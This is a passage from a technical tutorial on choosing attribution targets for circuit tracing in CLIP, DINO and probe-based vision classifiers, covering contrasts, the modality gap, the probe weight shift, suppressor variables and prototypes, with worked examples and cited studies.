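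Near-synonyms cause the opposite problem, because one rival can take most of the weight. If the target is "heron", the list also contains "grey heron", and the picture scores 0.30 for each, "grey heron" takes 88% of the rival weight. The graph then mostly reflects a difference in wording. ImageNet's labels include many closely related breeds and species, so it helps to check the largest $q_k$ before interpreting a log-probability graph.

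Contributions to the log-probability also don't add up to its value. In the three-class example, they add up to 0.24, which is the heron's scaled score minus the probability-weighted average score, whereas $\log p_c$ is −0.13. A contrast with fixed weights avoids this. It also compares the classes in the same way for every picture, so their graphs are easier to compare.

### The component that all prompts share

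Text vectors for different classes resemble one another. One can write each as a shared part plus a part of its own, $t_c = m + d_c$, where $m$ is usually the average over the class list. Let $v_i$ be what feature $i$ adds to the embedding per unit of activation. Its contribution to the similarity is

$$\frac{a_i}{\|e\|}\,\big(m \cdot v_i + d_c \cdot v_i\big),$$

and the first term is the same for every class. A feature aligned with $m$ gets the same credit in the graphs for "heron", "egret" and "teapot", even when the picture contains no teapot. In a contrast between two classes, $m$ drops out:

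$$t_c - t_r = d_c - d_r.$$

It also drops out of the log-probability, because the weights $p_k$ add up to 1. Subtracting the average of the other $K-1$ classes, rather than of all $K$, gives $\frac{K}{K-1}d_c$. This has the same direction as $d_c$, so a proportional pruning rule gives the same result either way.

As an example, take an embedding with three coordinates and text vectors of roughly unit length: (0.7, 0.5, 0.5) for heron, (0.7, 0.5, −0.5) for egret and (0.7, −0.7, 0) for teapot. Three features are active. One fires on photographs of any kind and adds (2, 0, 0), one fires on feathers and adds (0, 1, 0), and one fires on grey plumage and adds (0, 0, 1). Their contributions, leaving out the common factor $1/\|e\|$, are:

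| Target | Photograph | Feathers | Grey plumage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Egret | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Teapot | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Heron minus egret | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Heron minus teapot | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Heron minus the average of both | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The photograph feature dominates all three single-class targets and drops out of every contrast. A contrast can also remove useful evidence. The feather feature is good evidence for a heron, but the comparison with an egret removes it because both birds have feathers. To find out how CLIP recognises the bird at all, it is better to choose distant rivals or the average of a broad list.

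The shared part seems to be large in CLIP. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 across all pairs of 5,000 captions. For a large set of unit vectors, the average pairwise cosine roughly equals the squared length of their mean, so $m$ would have a length of about 0.71, and the shared part would account for about half the squared length of a typical text embedding. Class prompts built from one template are probably more alike than captions are.

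CLIP's pictures also cluster, with an average cosine of 0.47, but they cluster elsewhere. Liang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap and defined it as the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. Its length in CLIP is 0.82. If the three figures describe the same embeddings, they imply that an average picture and an average caption have a dot product of

$$\frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15.$$

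A single-class score would thus include about 0.15 that has nothing to do with the class.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to random initialisation, which places the two encoders' outputs in different narrow cones, and partly to the contrastive loss. In their experiments, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 when they trained a model from scratch, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they aligned the two cones before training. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) puts more weight on the loss, because the gap remained in an idealised setting without the other proposed causes. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes the gap as still often pronounced in CLIP-style encoders.

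The modality gap affects the value of any single similarity, which matters more for choosing a target than what causes the gap. Closing the gap before tracing, by shifting the image and text embeddings towards each other, changes the classifier. When Liang and colleagues shifted both sets of embeddings and rescaled them to unit length, the best setting raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.13% to 90.81%. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which narrowing the gap after training lowered performance. Using a contrast as the target removes the shared text component without changing the classifier.

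Researchers working on heat maps encountered the shared component early. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) compared maps of where an image matches a label with the map for an empty string, and found them similar. It attributes the similarity to redundant features common to all classes, and removes them by subtracting the class average. Gandelsman and colleagues likewise subtract a heat map averaged over all ImageNet class descriptions.

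The empty string's vector can replace $m$, and *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), which applies the method to encoders of geographic location, lists it as an alternative to the class average. This choice doesn't depend on a class list, but if the empty string's vector is $m + r$, the target becomes $d_c - r$, and the remainder $-r$ again affects every class equally. One can test for this by tracing a few unrelated classes on the same picture and checking whether the same features rank highest for all of them.

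### Text directions inside the encoder

Gandelsman and colleagues used text vectors to decompose CLIP without sparse features. They split each attention sublayer's contribution to the class token into one term for each combination of head and patch. After projection into the embedding space, each term's dot product with $t_c$ is the amount that one patch adds to the class score through one head. This corresponds to the first backward step of a circuit trace. It covers only direct effects, so it omits any effect a head has through later heads.

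In one experiment, replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over ImageNet's validation images reduced accuracy only from 70.22% to 67.04% in the base-size model and from 75.25% to 74.12% in the large one. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. A transcoder graph for a text contrast will therefore probably run mainly through attention, with many MLP features acting indirectly.

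MLP features could still look important in a single-class graph despite the experiment's result. Replacing an output with its average keeps the part that is the same for every image, and accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. So an MLP feature that adds a constant amount along $m$ could rank near the top of a single-class graph without influencing the classification.

They also used text to describe what each head does. Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, starts from 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. For a given head, it picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction, and repeats. Some heads specialise. The top sentences for one head were about colours, for another about counting, and for a third about places. Replacing each head's output in the last four layers of the large model with its projection onto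 60 such directions, and everything else with averages, reduced accuracy from 75.25% to 72.77%.

The descriptions were useful for choosing which heads to remove. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background often misleads a classifier, removing the heads for location raised the large model's accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%. But not every head had a clear role. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), which studies an older, convolutional version of CLIP, argues that a model has fewer heads than concepts to learn, so one head has to serve several concepts. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TEXTSPAN to six models and found the larger ones generally easier to interpret.

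### Attributing a class score to sparse features

Sparse features offer a finer division than heads. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the class token after CLIP's last layer, keeping the 64 strongest features per picture. Their target is the cosine similarity between the picture and the class name. They multiply each feature's activation by the full gradient of this cosine, in which the length of $e$ can vary. Apart from a positive scale factor, feature $j$ receives

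$$a_j\,\big[\cos(v_j, t_c) - \cos(v_j, e)\,\cos(e, t_c)\big].$$

Their derivation also differentiates the final layer normalisation but neglects its bias, which makes the extra terms cancel. Without the bias, $\sigma$ only rescales the embedding, and the cosine does not depend on scale. Freezing $\sigma$ therefore makes little difference to the full cosine gradient.

To test the scores, the team took 50 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes, removed up to ten top-ranked features one at a time, and measured how far the cosine fell. They also started with all features off and restored them in order of rank. The full gradient did well in both tests. A simpler score, the activation times $\cos(v_j, t_c)$, did about as well as the gradient at deletion but often worse at restoration. This score lacks the gradient's second term, so it resembles the fixed-length target. The team suggests that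 interactions between features matter more when only a few are on.

Both tests measure the cosine for a single class. Removing a feature aligned with $m$ lowers this cosine just as removing a heron feature does, so the tests can't show whether a ranking is specific to the class. For a contrast target, measuring the margin over a rival class would be more informative.

Dreyer and colleagues then looked for pictures that score highly for a class they don't belong to, and flagged features that contributed at least three standard deviations more than they do on the class's own pictures. They found over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

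- words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- words written in the picture
- misleading correlations between objects and their surroundings

Wrapping the class name in a template such as "an image of..." helped with written words but less with double meanings. The vector for "crane" combines the bird and the machine, so a trace from it will reflect both. A researcher interested only in the bird should include "bird" in the prompt.

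In the same comparison, linear classifiers trained on the embeddings did better on ambiguity and written words, but worse on misleading correlations. In a medical example of such a correlation, the team trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Attributions showed that features for reddish backgrounds strongly influenced the classifier. When the team added red to the pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

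### Vi-CD

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions rather than gradients to find circuits for class scores. Its method, Vi-CD, was run on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (an open counterpart of OpenAI's model) and on a supervised ViT-B with ImageNet logits. Each node is a whole attention head or MLP, and each edge carries what one component adds to another's input through the residual stream. All heads in a layer share one input node, which cuts the number of edges to test by a factor of roughly the number of heads per layer.

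For each class, the team took 128 pictures that the model classified correctly. Each picture has a counterpart in which software replaced the object with plausible background. The algorithm goes through the edges one by one and replaces each edge's value with its value from the inpainted picture. If the "target logit difference" hardly changes, the edge stays replaced. Otherwise, it becomes part of the circuit. (An appendix states the opposite rule, but keeping the edges that matter least would not produce accurate circuits.) The team then tested each circuit by running the model with only those edges intact and measuring accuracy on the class.

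On the supervised model, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. On both models, its circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from EAP-IG, the best gradient-based method tested. EAP-IG uses gradients averaged over several intermediate steps to estimate the effect of replacing an edge. Vi-CD is much slower because it tests every edge at least once. Some of the tenfold gain could come from the choice of attribution target, since the gradient-based baselines used the target logit and Vi-CD used the target logit difference.

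#### What the OpenCLIP circuits explain

The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of OpenCLIP's class scores. A figure caption refers to linear-probe performance, which would mean a classifier trained on the embeddings. But the main text defines the logits as dot products between image and text embeddings. One appendix specifies a zero-shot ImageNet matrix derived from text, and another refers to the full matrix of text embeddings. The caption is most likely a mistake, and the OpenCLIP circuits use text targets.

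The paper gives no formula for the target logit difference. It could mean the change in the target class's score when an edge is replaced, or the margin between the target class and a rival. The first would be a single-class target and would contain $m$. Even so, the inpainted pictures remove much of the shared component. If part of the model gives the same output with and without the heron, replacing that output has no effect on any score, so a head that responds to photographs in general drops out. This method contrasts two inputs instead of two classes. Unlike a contrast with "egret", it keeps heads that respond to feathers, because inpainting removes the feathers along with the bird.

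The pruning thresholds depend on the scale of the scores. They are between about 0.0005 and 0.001 for OpenCLIP, and between about 0.016 and 0.07 for the supervised model. CLIP's scores are dot products of unit vectors and can't exceed 1, whereas supervised logits are unbounded. Dividing by a temperature of 1/100 would make the OpenCLIP thresholds 0.05 to 0.1, close to those of the supervised model. One therefore can't simply reuse a threshold from one model on another, and should say whether the scores include the temperature.

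The team also tried pruning by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual criterion for language models, which measures how far the whole distribution over classes moves when an edge is replaced. Pruning this way keeps any edge that shifts probability between classes, including edges that only affect whether "teapot" ranks above "kettle". The team preferred the logit difference because it tracks the decision about one class. They swept 15 thresholds for each criterion and plotted accuracy against sparsity. The comparison isn't a firm basis for choosing between the two, because they don't state which did better, and the text and the figure caption are inconsistent about whether the circuits are for classes or for misleading text.

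#### Overlap and reruns

Related classes had similar circuits. The team measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The Pembroke corgi circuit overlapped more with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the circuits for the revolver or the tench, a fish. The revolver circuit overlapped most with the circuits for other guns.

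Circuits for one class also varied between runs. With a different sample of 128 pictures each time, the Jaccard similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 100 edges would share about 82. About 34.5% of edges appeared in at least nine runs out of ten, and edges from attention heads were the least stable. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits. The team attributes the variation to redundant paths in the model, which let partly different circuits do the same job. Anyone who compares circuits for two targets needs this baseline, because a similarity of 0.7 between "heron" and "egret" could also occur between two runs for "heron" alone.

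In another experiment, the team searched for circuits that distinguish two classes, using equal numbers of pictures from each. Most of the edges in these circuits were also in both of the circuits found for the individual classes. A contrast could still reveal differences that a single-class target misses, because an edge between whole components carries many features at once, so "heron" and "egret" could use the same edge for different information. A transcoder graph could separate these features.

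#### Defence against misleading text

CLIP often misclassifies a picture when someone writes the name of another object on it. To find the edges responsible, the team reversed the usual set-up and treated the picture with the word as the clean input and the picture without it as the corrupted one. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs on the two versions. At test time they subtracted the part of the component's output that pointed in this direction. The results below are averages over 13 effective attack words, with the strength of the correction set to cut successful attacks by about 90%:

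| Placement of the text | Attack success | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Applying the correction to the same number of random edges reduced attacks much less. This result is good evidence that the circuit contains the path through which the written word affects the output, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete or unique.

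Żukowska and colleagues also applied the same correction along the class circuits for guns in a benchmark that inserts dangerous words into captions. The rate at which harmless pictures retrieved a manipulated caption fell from 11.7% to about 5%, compared with about 9% for random edges. A circuit traced from a few ImageNet labels thus affected how the encoder matched pictures with sentences outside the class list.

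### Does a text target only find what the prompt names?

Text targets can reveal features that nobody thought to write into the prompt. The prompt fixes a direction, and the trace returns whatever moved the embedding along it, whether or not anyone has a word for it. In the failure cases of Dreyer and colleagues, for example, the prompt named an ImageNet class, but the attributions led to lettering in the picture or to another object that tends to appear nearby.

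Their method can also search deliberately for such features, by looking for those that are highly relevant to the class score but whose top pictures have low similarity to every label in a large vocabulary. Using activation in place of relevance, they found features for clip art, scenes from video games and maps of US states, none of which the ImageNet vocabulary covers. Because they used activation, the results show that CLIP has these features but not that the features influence any particular class.

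Attribution to class scores misses features that affect none of the chosen scores. With 10 classes, the differences between text vectors span at most 9 of the 512 dimensions in CLIP's base embedding. A feature that acts only in the other 503 gets no credit for the difference between any two class scores, although it may matter for finding similar pictures or for another model that reads the embedding. The text vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes could span the whole space, but if they hardly differ along some direction, features there will still rank low.

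Evidence on how many features this affects is hard to interpret. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, raised individual features to their maximum and recorded how the probabilities over a vocabulary of 5,000 terms changed. Of the 12,000 features they tested in one deep layer, 1,322 had a clear effect by their criterion, and about 100 of these could push all the probability onto one term. Many of the rest had almost no effect or spread it over hundreds of terms. The vocabulary may lack the right words for these features, but Joseph and colleagues also consider that they may have little effect on CLIP's output or may work only together with others.

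Gandelsman and colleagues recovered high accuracy from 60 text directions per head, but they measured it with class prompts. That accuracy would not drop if the embedding lost information that has no effect on the class scores.

A more direct check is to subtract the mean from a set of image embeddings, project them onto the span of the vectors $d_c$, and measure how much of their variance is left over. The leftover part does not affect any contrast between the listed classes. If it is large, adding prompts may reduce it. A direction taken from the leftover part can also serve as a target, even when no prompt describes it.

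## Trained linear heads and class prototypes

To trace "heron" through DINO, one has to define the class with pictures. One way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor that takes the output of a frozen encoder as its input. For an embedding $e$, it computes

$$y = We + b,$$

where row $w_c$ of the matrix $W$ belongs to class $c$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ but leaves the encoder unchanged. The logit $y_c = w_c \cdot e + b_c$ can then serve as the attribution target, with $w_c$ as the target vector. The bias $b_c$ is one more constant that belongs to no feature. Probes are also useful with CLIP when a class is easier to show than to describe.

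### From probe to seed vector

To explain why the head classifies a picture as a heron rather than an egret, one traces the difference between the two logits, with $w = w_{\text{heron}} - w_{\text{egret}}$. A two-class probe with a single output has only one weight vector, which already contrasts the positive class with the pictures used as negative examples. Choosing these pictures is like choosing the rival class for a text contrast.

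Many training scripts first standardise the embedding by subtracting each coordinate's mean $m_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$. The weights then apply to $(e_j - m_j)/s_j$, so each weight must be divided by $s_j$ before it goes into the seed-vector formula. Otherwise, the trace starts from a different direction than the one the probe uses.

The seed also depends on the probe's input. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, mention three forms of image representation: the final class token, the average of the final patch tokens, and the average of the class tokens from all layers. The third form gives earlier layers more weight, because a feature's output stays in the residual stream. In a 12-layer encoder, a feature that writes to the class token in layer 1 is present in all twelve averaged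 states, while a feature in layer 12 is present in one. Ignoring normalisation, their direct contributions have weights of 1 and 1/12. If the layers are concatenated instead of averaged, $w$ splits into one block per layer, and each block needs its own seed vector.

With CLIP, a probe can read the class token before or after the projection $P$. If it reads the token before $P$, then $P$ drops out of the formula for $q$, and features in directions that $P$ discards can receive credit. The trace then explains the probe's score, but some of the features it credits may not affect the embedding that CLIP's users search with.

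Direct credit may also spread over more layers in DINO than in CLIP. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the layers' contributions with their averages, starting from the last layer, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to zero after they replaced a few layers in CLIP and DINOv2, but only after they replaced more than half of the layers in DINO and the supervised models, which had all learned from ImageNet. The team concludes that these models store class information redundantly, and a probe can draw on several copies of it.

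### The shift that softmax leaves free

Researchers usually train a probe with several classes by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the right class. Suppose one adds the same vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class. Each logit rises by $\Delta \cdot e$, and the new probabilities are

$$\frac{\exp(y_c + \Delta \cdot e)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k + \Delta \cdot e)} = \frac{\exp(\Delta \cdot e)\exp(y_c)}{\exp(\Delta \cdot e)\sum_k \exp(y_k)} = \frac{\exp(y_c)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k)}.$$

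Adding the same vector $\Delta$ to every class's weight vector $w_c$ doesn't change the predictions or the loss for any picture. But it does change attributions to a single logit. A feature with activation $a_i$ that adds $v_i$ to the embedding per unit of activation then contributes $a_i(w_c \cdot v_i + \Delta \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of class $c$. $\Delta$ cancels in the difference between two logits.

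The embedding $e = (3, 2)$ from the earlier example, made up of $A = (2,0)$, $B = (0,1)$ and $C = (1,1)$, shows how much this can matter. Take a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ for class 1 and $(0, 1)$ for class 2, and add $\Delta = (-1, 1)$ to both:

| Target | Weights | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, original | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Class 1, shifted | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
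| Class 1 minus class 2, either probe | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A is the largest contributor in the first row and contributes nothing in the second, although the two probes classify every possible picture identically.

$\Delta$ depends on initialisation and regularisation because the loss doesn't determine it. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - t_k)\,e$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Over the classes, $p_k$ and $t_k$ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero and plain gradient descent never moves the average weight vector $\bar w$ from its random starting point. A penalty on the squared weights pulls $\bar w$ towards zero. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of each weight separately, which can make $\bar w$ drift.

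A simple remedy is to use $w_c - \bar w$ as the target vector. It doesn't depend on $\Delta$ and, like the standard target in language models, is a contrast with the average.

Another remedy is to train the head with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$-\sum_c \Big[t_c \log g(y_c) + (1-t_c)\log\big(1-g(y_c)\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

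Raising all logits together now raises the probabilities of the wrong classes, which increases the loss. The data therefore constrain each class's logit individually, so one can trace it without comparing it to another class's logit.

### *How to Probe*

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much the way the head is trained affects explanations when the encoder stays frozen. They first built two probes that differed only by a common shift, and explained the same class for each with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network to the pixels. They tested on grids of images from different classes, and measured localisation as the share of positive credit that landed in the target class's cell. One probe scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

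In the main experiment they trained linear probes on ImageNet with each of the two losses, on encoders from several kinds of pretraining. For a convolutional network, ResNet-50, the LRP localisation scores were:

| Pretraining of the encoder | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

MoCo v2 and BYOL are two other ways of training without labels. Changing the loss mattered more than the choice of pretraining, and the pattern held for several other explanation methods. GradCAM and the input multiplied by its gradient improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain.

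The gains for ordinary vision transformers were smaller and depended on the method. For a base-size DINO model, localisation rose by 11.7 points with a method that propagates relevance through attention layers, and by 5.3 with one based on interventions. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77.2% and 77.6%. When the team measured localisation with bounding boxes on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the relevance method improved by only 0.2 points across objects of all sizes. Attention rollout's gain of 4.8 points is puzzling, because the paper describes the method as multiplying attention matrices, which are identical for both heads when the encoder is frozen. The team may have used a class-dependent variant or scored the two heads on different pictures.

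None of these methods traces transcoder features, but the shift enters a transcoder graph even more directly, through the dot product $w_c \cdot v_i$. The localisation score also counts only positive credit, as MassFlow does, and a shift can change which contributions are positive. The main experiments compare the two losses but don't include a cross-entropy head with $\bar w$ subtracted, so we don't know how much of the gain this subtraction would bring. It would remove the arbitrary shift exactly, but binary cross-entropy and cross-entropy heads can also differ in other ways.

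Gairola and colleagues also tried heads with two or three layers. With B-cos layers, a three-layer head on DINO's ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localisation of integrated-gradients explanations from 70% to 89%. With conventional layers, localisation on the ImageNet grids fell. A nonlinear head has no single target vector, so the trace has to pass through the head as well. A B-cos layer multiplies each linear output by a power of the cosine between the input and that output's weights. Holding these factors fixed, as with $\sigma$ in layer normalisation, reduces the whole head to one vector $w$ for a given picture. This vector differs between pictures, which makes their graphs harder to compare.

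### Class prototypes

A class prototype is the average embedding of a set of pictures of one class,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} e_i .$$

No training is involved, so the target depends on the sample of pictures but not on a loss, an optimiser or a random seed. One can trace $\mu_c \cdot e$ or the contrast $(\mu_c - \mu_r)\cdot e$. The contrast has a simple geometric meaning:

$$\|e-\mu_r\|^2 - \|e-\mu_c\|^2 = 2(\mu_c-\mu_r)\cdot e + \|\mu_r\|^2 - \|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

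Up to a constant, it measures how much closer the image is to one prototype than to the other. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* uses a prototype target for DINOv2.

Like a single text vector, a single prototype includes a component shared by all classes. Subtracting the average over all classes removes it and leaves $\mu_c - \bar\mu$. If a softmax probe starts with all weights at zero and every class has the same number of images, the first step of gradient descent on the full dataset sets $w_c$ to a multiple of this vector. Further training changes the direction of the weights.

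### What a probe learns beyond the prototype

Suppose two coordinates of an embedding are

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ is 1 for herons and −1 for egrets, and $d$ is noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with the class. Since $x_1 - x_2 = s$, a good probe uses $w = (1, -1)$ and separates the classes perfectly. The prototypes are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so half their difference gives $w = (1, 0)$.

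| Picture | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probe score | Prototype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, $d = 3$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Egret, $d = 3$ | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Heron, $d = -3$ | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The probe assigns as much attribution to $x_2$ as to $x_1$, although $x_2$ carries no information about the class. The prototypes assign attribution only to $x_1$, but they are less accurate, because with the boundary at zero they misclassify the second and third pictures.

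The case comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which is about recordings of brain activity. Researchers in that field train classifiers on many measurement channels and are tempted to read large weights as signs of where a mental process takes place. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. In their second example, the class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the second channel, which has no class information, gets twice the weight of the first. Using it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

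Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the weights for general coefficients, and the weight on the suppressor grows in magnitude as the noise in it gets weaker. If $x_2$ were $0.1d$ instead of $d$, the probe would need a weight of −10 on it. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write that lighting, weather or an object in front of the bird could act as suppressors in images. They add that the weights alone can't reveal a variable's role, since the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence if the inputs were independent.

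Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish a backward model, which computes the class from the data, from a forward model, which describes how the data vary with the class. A probe is a backward model. For the linear case, they give a transformation from one to the other. With one target, it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_e\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w \cdot e)},$$

where $\Sigma_e$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Entry $j$ of the pattern $a$ is proportional to the covariance between coordinate $j$ and the probe's output. In both examples, $a$ is proportional to $(1, 0)$.

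The transformation also shows how probes and prototypes are related. The classical linear discriminant for two classes with a shared within-class covariance $\Sigma$ has weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_r),$$

so its pattern points in the same direction as the difference between the prototypes. If the noise has equal strength in all directions and no correlations, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity and the two targets coincide.

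Regularisation moves a probe along the line between them. If one fits $s$ in the worked case by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, and $d$ has variance $v$, the weights are proportional to

$$(v + \lambda,\; -v).$$

Without a penalty, this is $(1, -1)$. At $\lambda = v$ it is $(1, -0.5)$, and it approaches $(1, 0)$ as the penalty grows. Two researchers who train probes on the same pictures with different penalties can therefore get different circuits, even when both trace a contrast.

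### The same case with sparse features

The conclusion is different for features, which are the nodes of an attribution graph. Suppose a single last-layer feature carries the noise and adds $(1, 1)$ to the embedding per unit of activation, while another carries the signal and adds $(1, 0)$. For the heron with $d = 3$, the probe target assigns 1 to the signal feature and $3 \times (1 - 1) = 0$ to the noise feature. The prototype target assigns them 1 and 3. Only the prototype target credits the noise here, because the probe's weights are perpendicular to the noise feature's direction.

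The suppressor reappears when the noise reaches the two coordinates through separate features. Let $F_1$ write only to $x_1$, with an activation of 4, and $F_2$ write only to $x_2$, with an activation of 3. In an earlier layer, feature $S$ supplies 1 of $F_1$'s input, and feature $N$ supplies the other 3 and all of $F_2$'s input. The table gives each feature's total effect on the target, with signs, and its scores under the two pruning rules described earlier:

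| Feature | Effect on probe | Effect on prototype | MassFlow, either target | Absolute influence, probe | Absolute influence, prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| $F_2$ | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| $N$ (noise) | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| $S$ (signal) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The noise feature has no net effect on the probe because its two paths cancel, yet both pruning rules rank it above the signal. MassFlow drops $F_2$, which removes the cancelling path, so the two targets produce the same circuit. Taking absolute values keeps both paths but adds their strengths, so they no longer cancel. With a probe target, each feature's signed total effect is therefore also worth computing, by multiplying the edges along each of its paths to the target and summing the products.

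Both targets have legitimate uses. $F_2$ belongs in an account of how the probe decides, since switching it off changes the score for this picture from 1 to 4. Someone auditing a heron detector built on DINO should trace the detector's own weights. The prototypes show more directly which parts of the embedding differ between herons and egrets. But neither graph shows whether a given feature carries class information. To test that, one can adapt the forward-model idea to features by computing the covariance between a feature's activation and the class label over many pictures. In the worked case, this covariance is positive for $S$ and zero for $N$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows in a similar two-variable problem that the covariance with the model's output gives the suppressor no importance.

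### Linear maps into CLIP's space

A third option brings text back. If a matrix $F$ maps DINO's embedding $e$ to an approximation of CLIP's embedding of the same picture, then CLIP's text vector $t_c$ gives the score

$$t_c \cdot (Fe) = (F^{\top} t_c)\cdot e,$$

so $F^{\top} t_c$ is a target vector in DINO's own space. Fitting $F$ takes pictures but no labels, and afterwards any sentence can serve as a target.

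Balasubramanian and colleagues built a more elaborate version. They split the embedding into the direct contributions $c_i$ of attention heads and MLPs, and trained a separate linear map $f_i$ for each by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \|f_i^{\top} f_i - I\|_F ,$$

where $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's embedding of the picture. The first term rewards agreement with CLIP. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without this penalty, a map could shrink a component's main direction and stretch a minor one, so that a head which mostly encodes shape might look like a head for texture. The penalty also limits the large compensating weights that suppressors call for.

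To test the maps, the team used DeiT, a supervised model whose own ImageNet head supplies reference descriptions. They described each component by its ten most dominant classes, once with DeiT's head and once through the map into CLIP's space:

| Method | Average cosine distance to CLIP's embedding | Descriptions that match exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One map for everything | 0.23 | 8% |
| Separate maps, no rotation penalty | 0.18 | 15.5% |
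| Separate maps with the penalty | 0.17 | 18.5% |

Even the best method reproduced fewer than two of the ten descriptions on average. The test is strict, since it counts "bookstore" as a miss when the reference has "library". Still, the share of descriptions reproduced rose from 8% to 18.5% with a modest change in cosine distance, so a map's overall fit is a poor guide to whether it treats individual components correctly.

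Separate maps also complicate the target. It becomes $\sum_i t_c \cdot f_i(c_i)$, which depends on how the embedding is split among the components, so two images with identical embeddings could get different scores. The backward pass must start at every component with its own vector $f_i^{\top} t_c$. A single map is simpler and keeps the target a function of the embedding, but by the team's measure it distorts the components more.

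Error in the map doesn't show up in the graph. If the mapped vector is $Fe = z_{\text{CLIP}} + r$, the contributions in the graph add up to $t_c \cdot z_{\text{CLIP}} + t_c \cdot r$, and no node marks the second term, because the error nodes cover only what the transcoders fail to reproduce. The graph correctly describes the direction $F^{\top} t_c$, but "heron" may be the wrong name for that direction. At a cosine distance of 0.23, the mapped vector is about 40 degrees from CLIP's, and after scaling to unit length, the part perpendicular to CLIP's vector has a length of 0.64. If this part pointed in a random direction in 512 dimensions, it would typically change a text score by about 0.03, more than the gap of 0.02 between "heron" and "egret" in the earlier example. Similar prompts share much of this error, so contrasts between them should be less affected.

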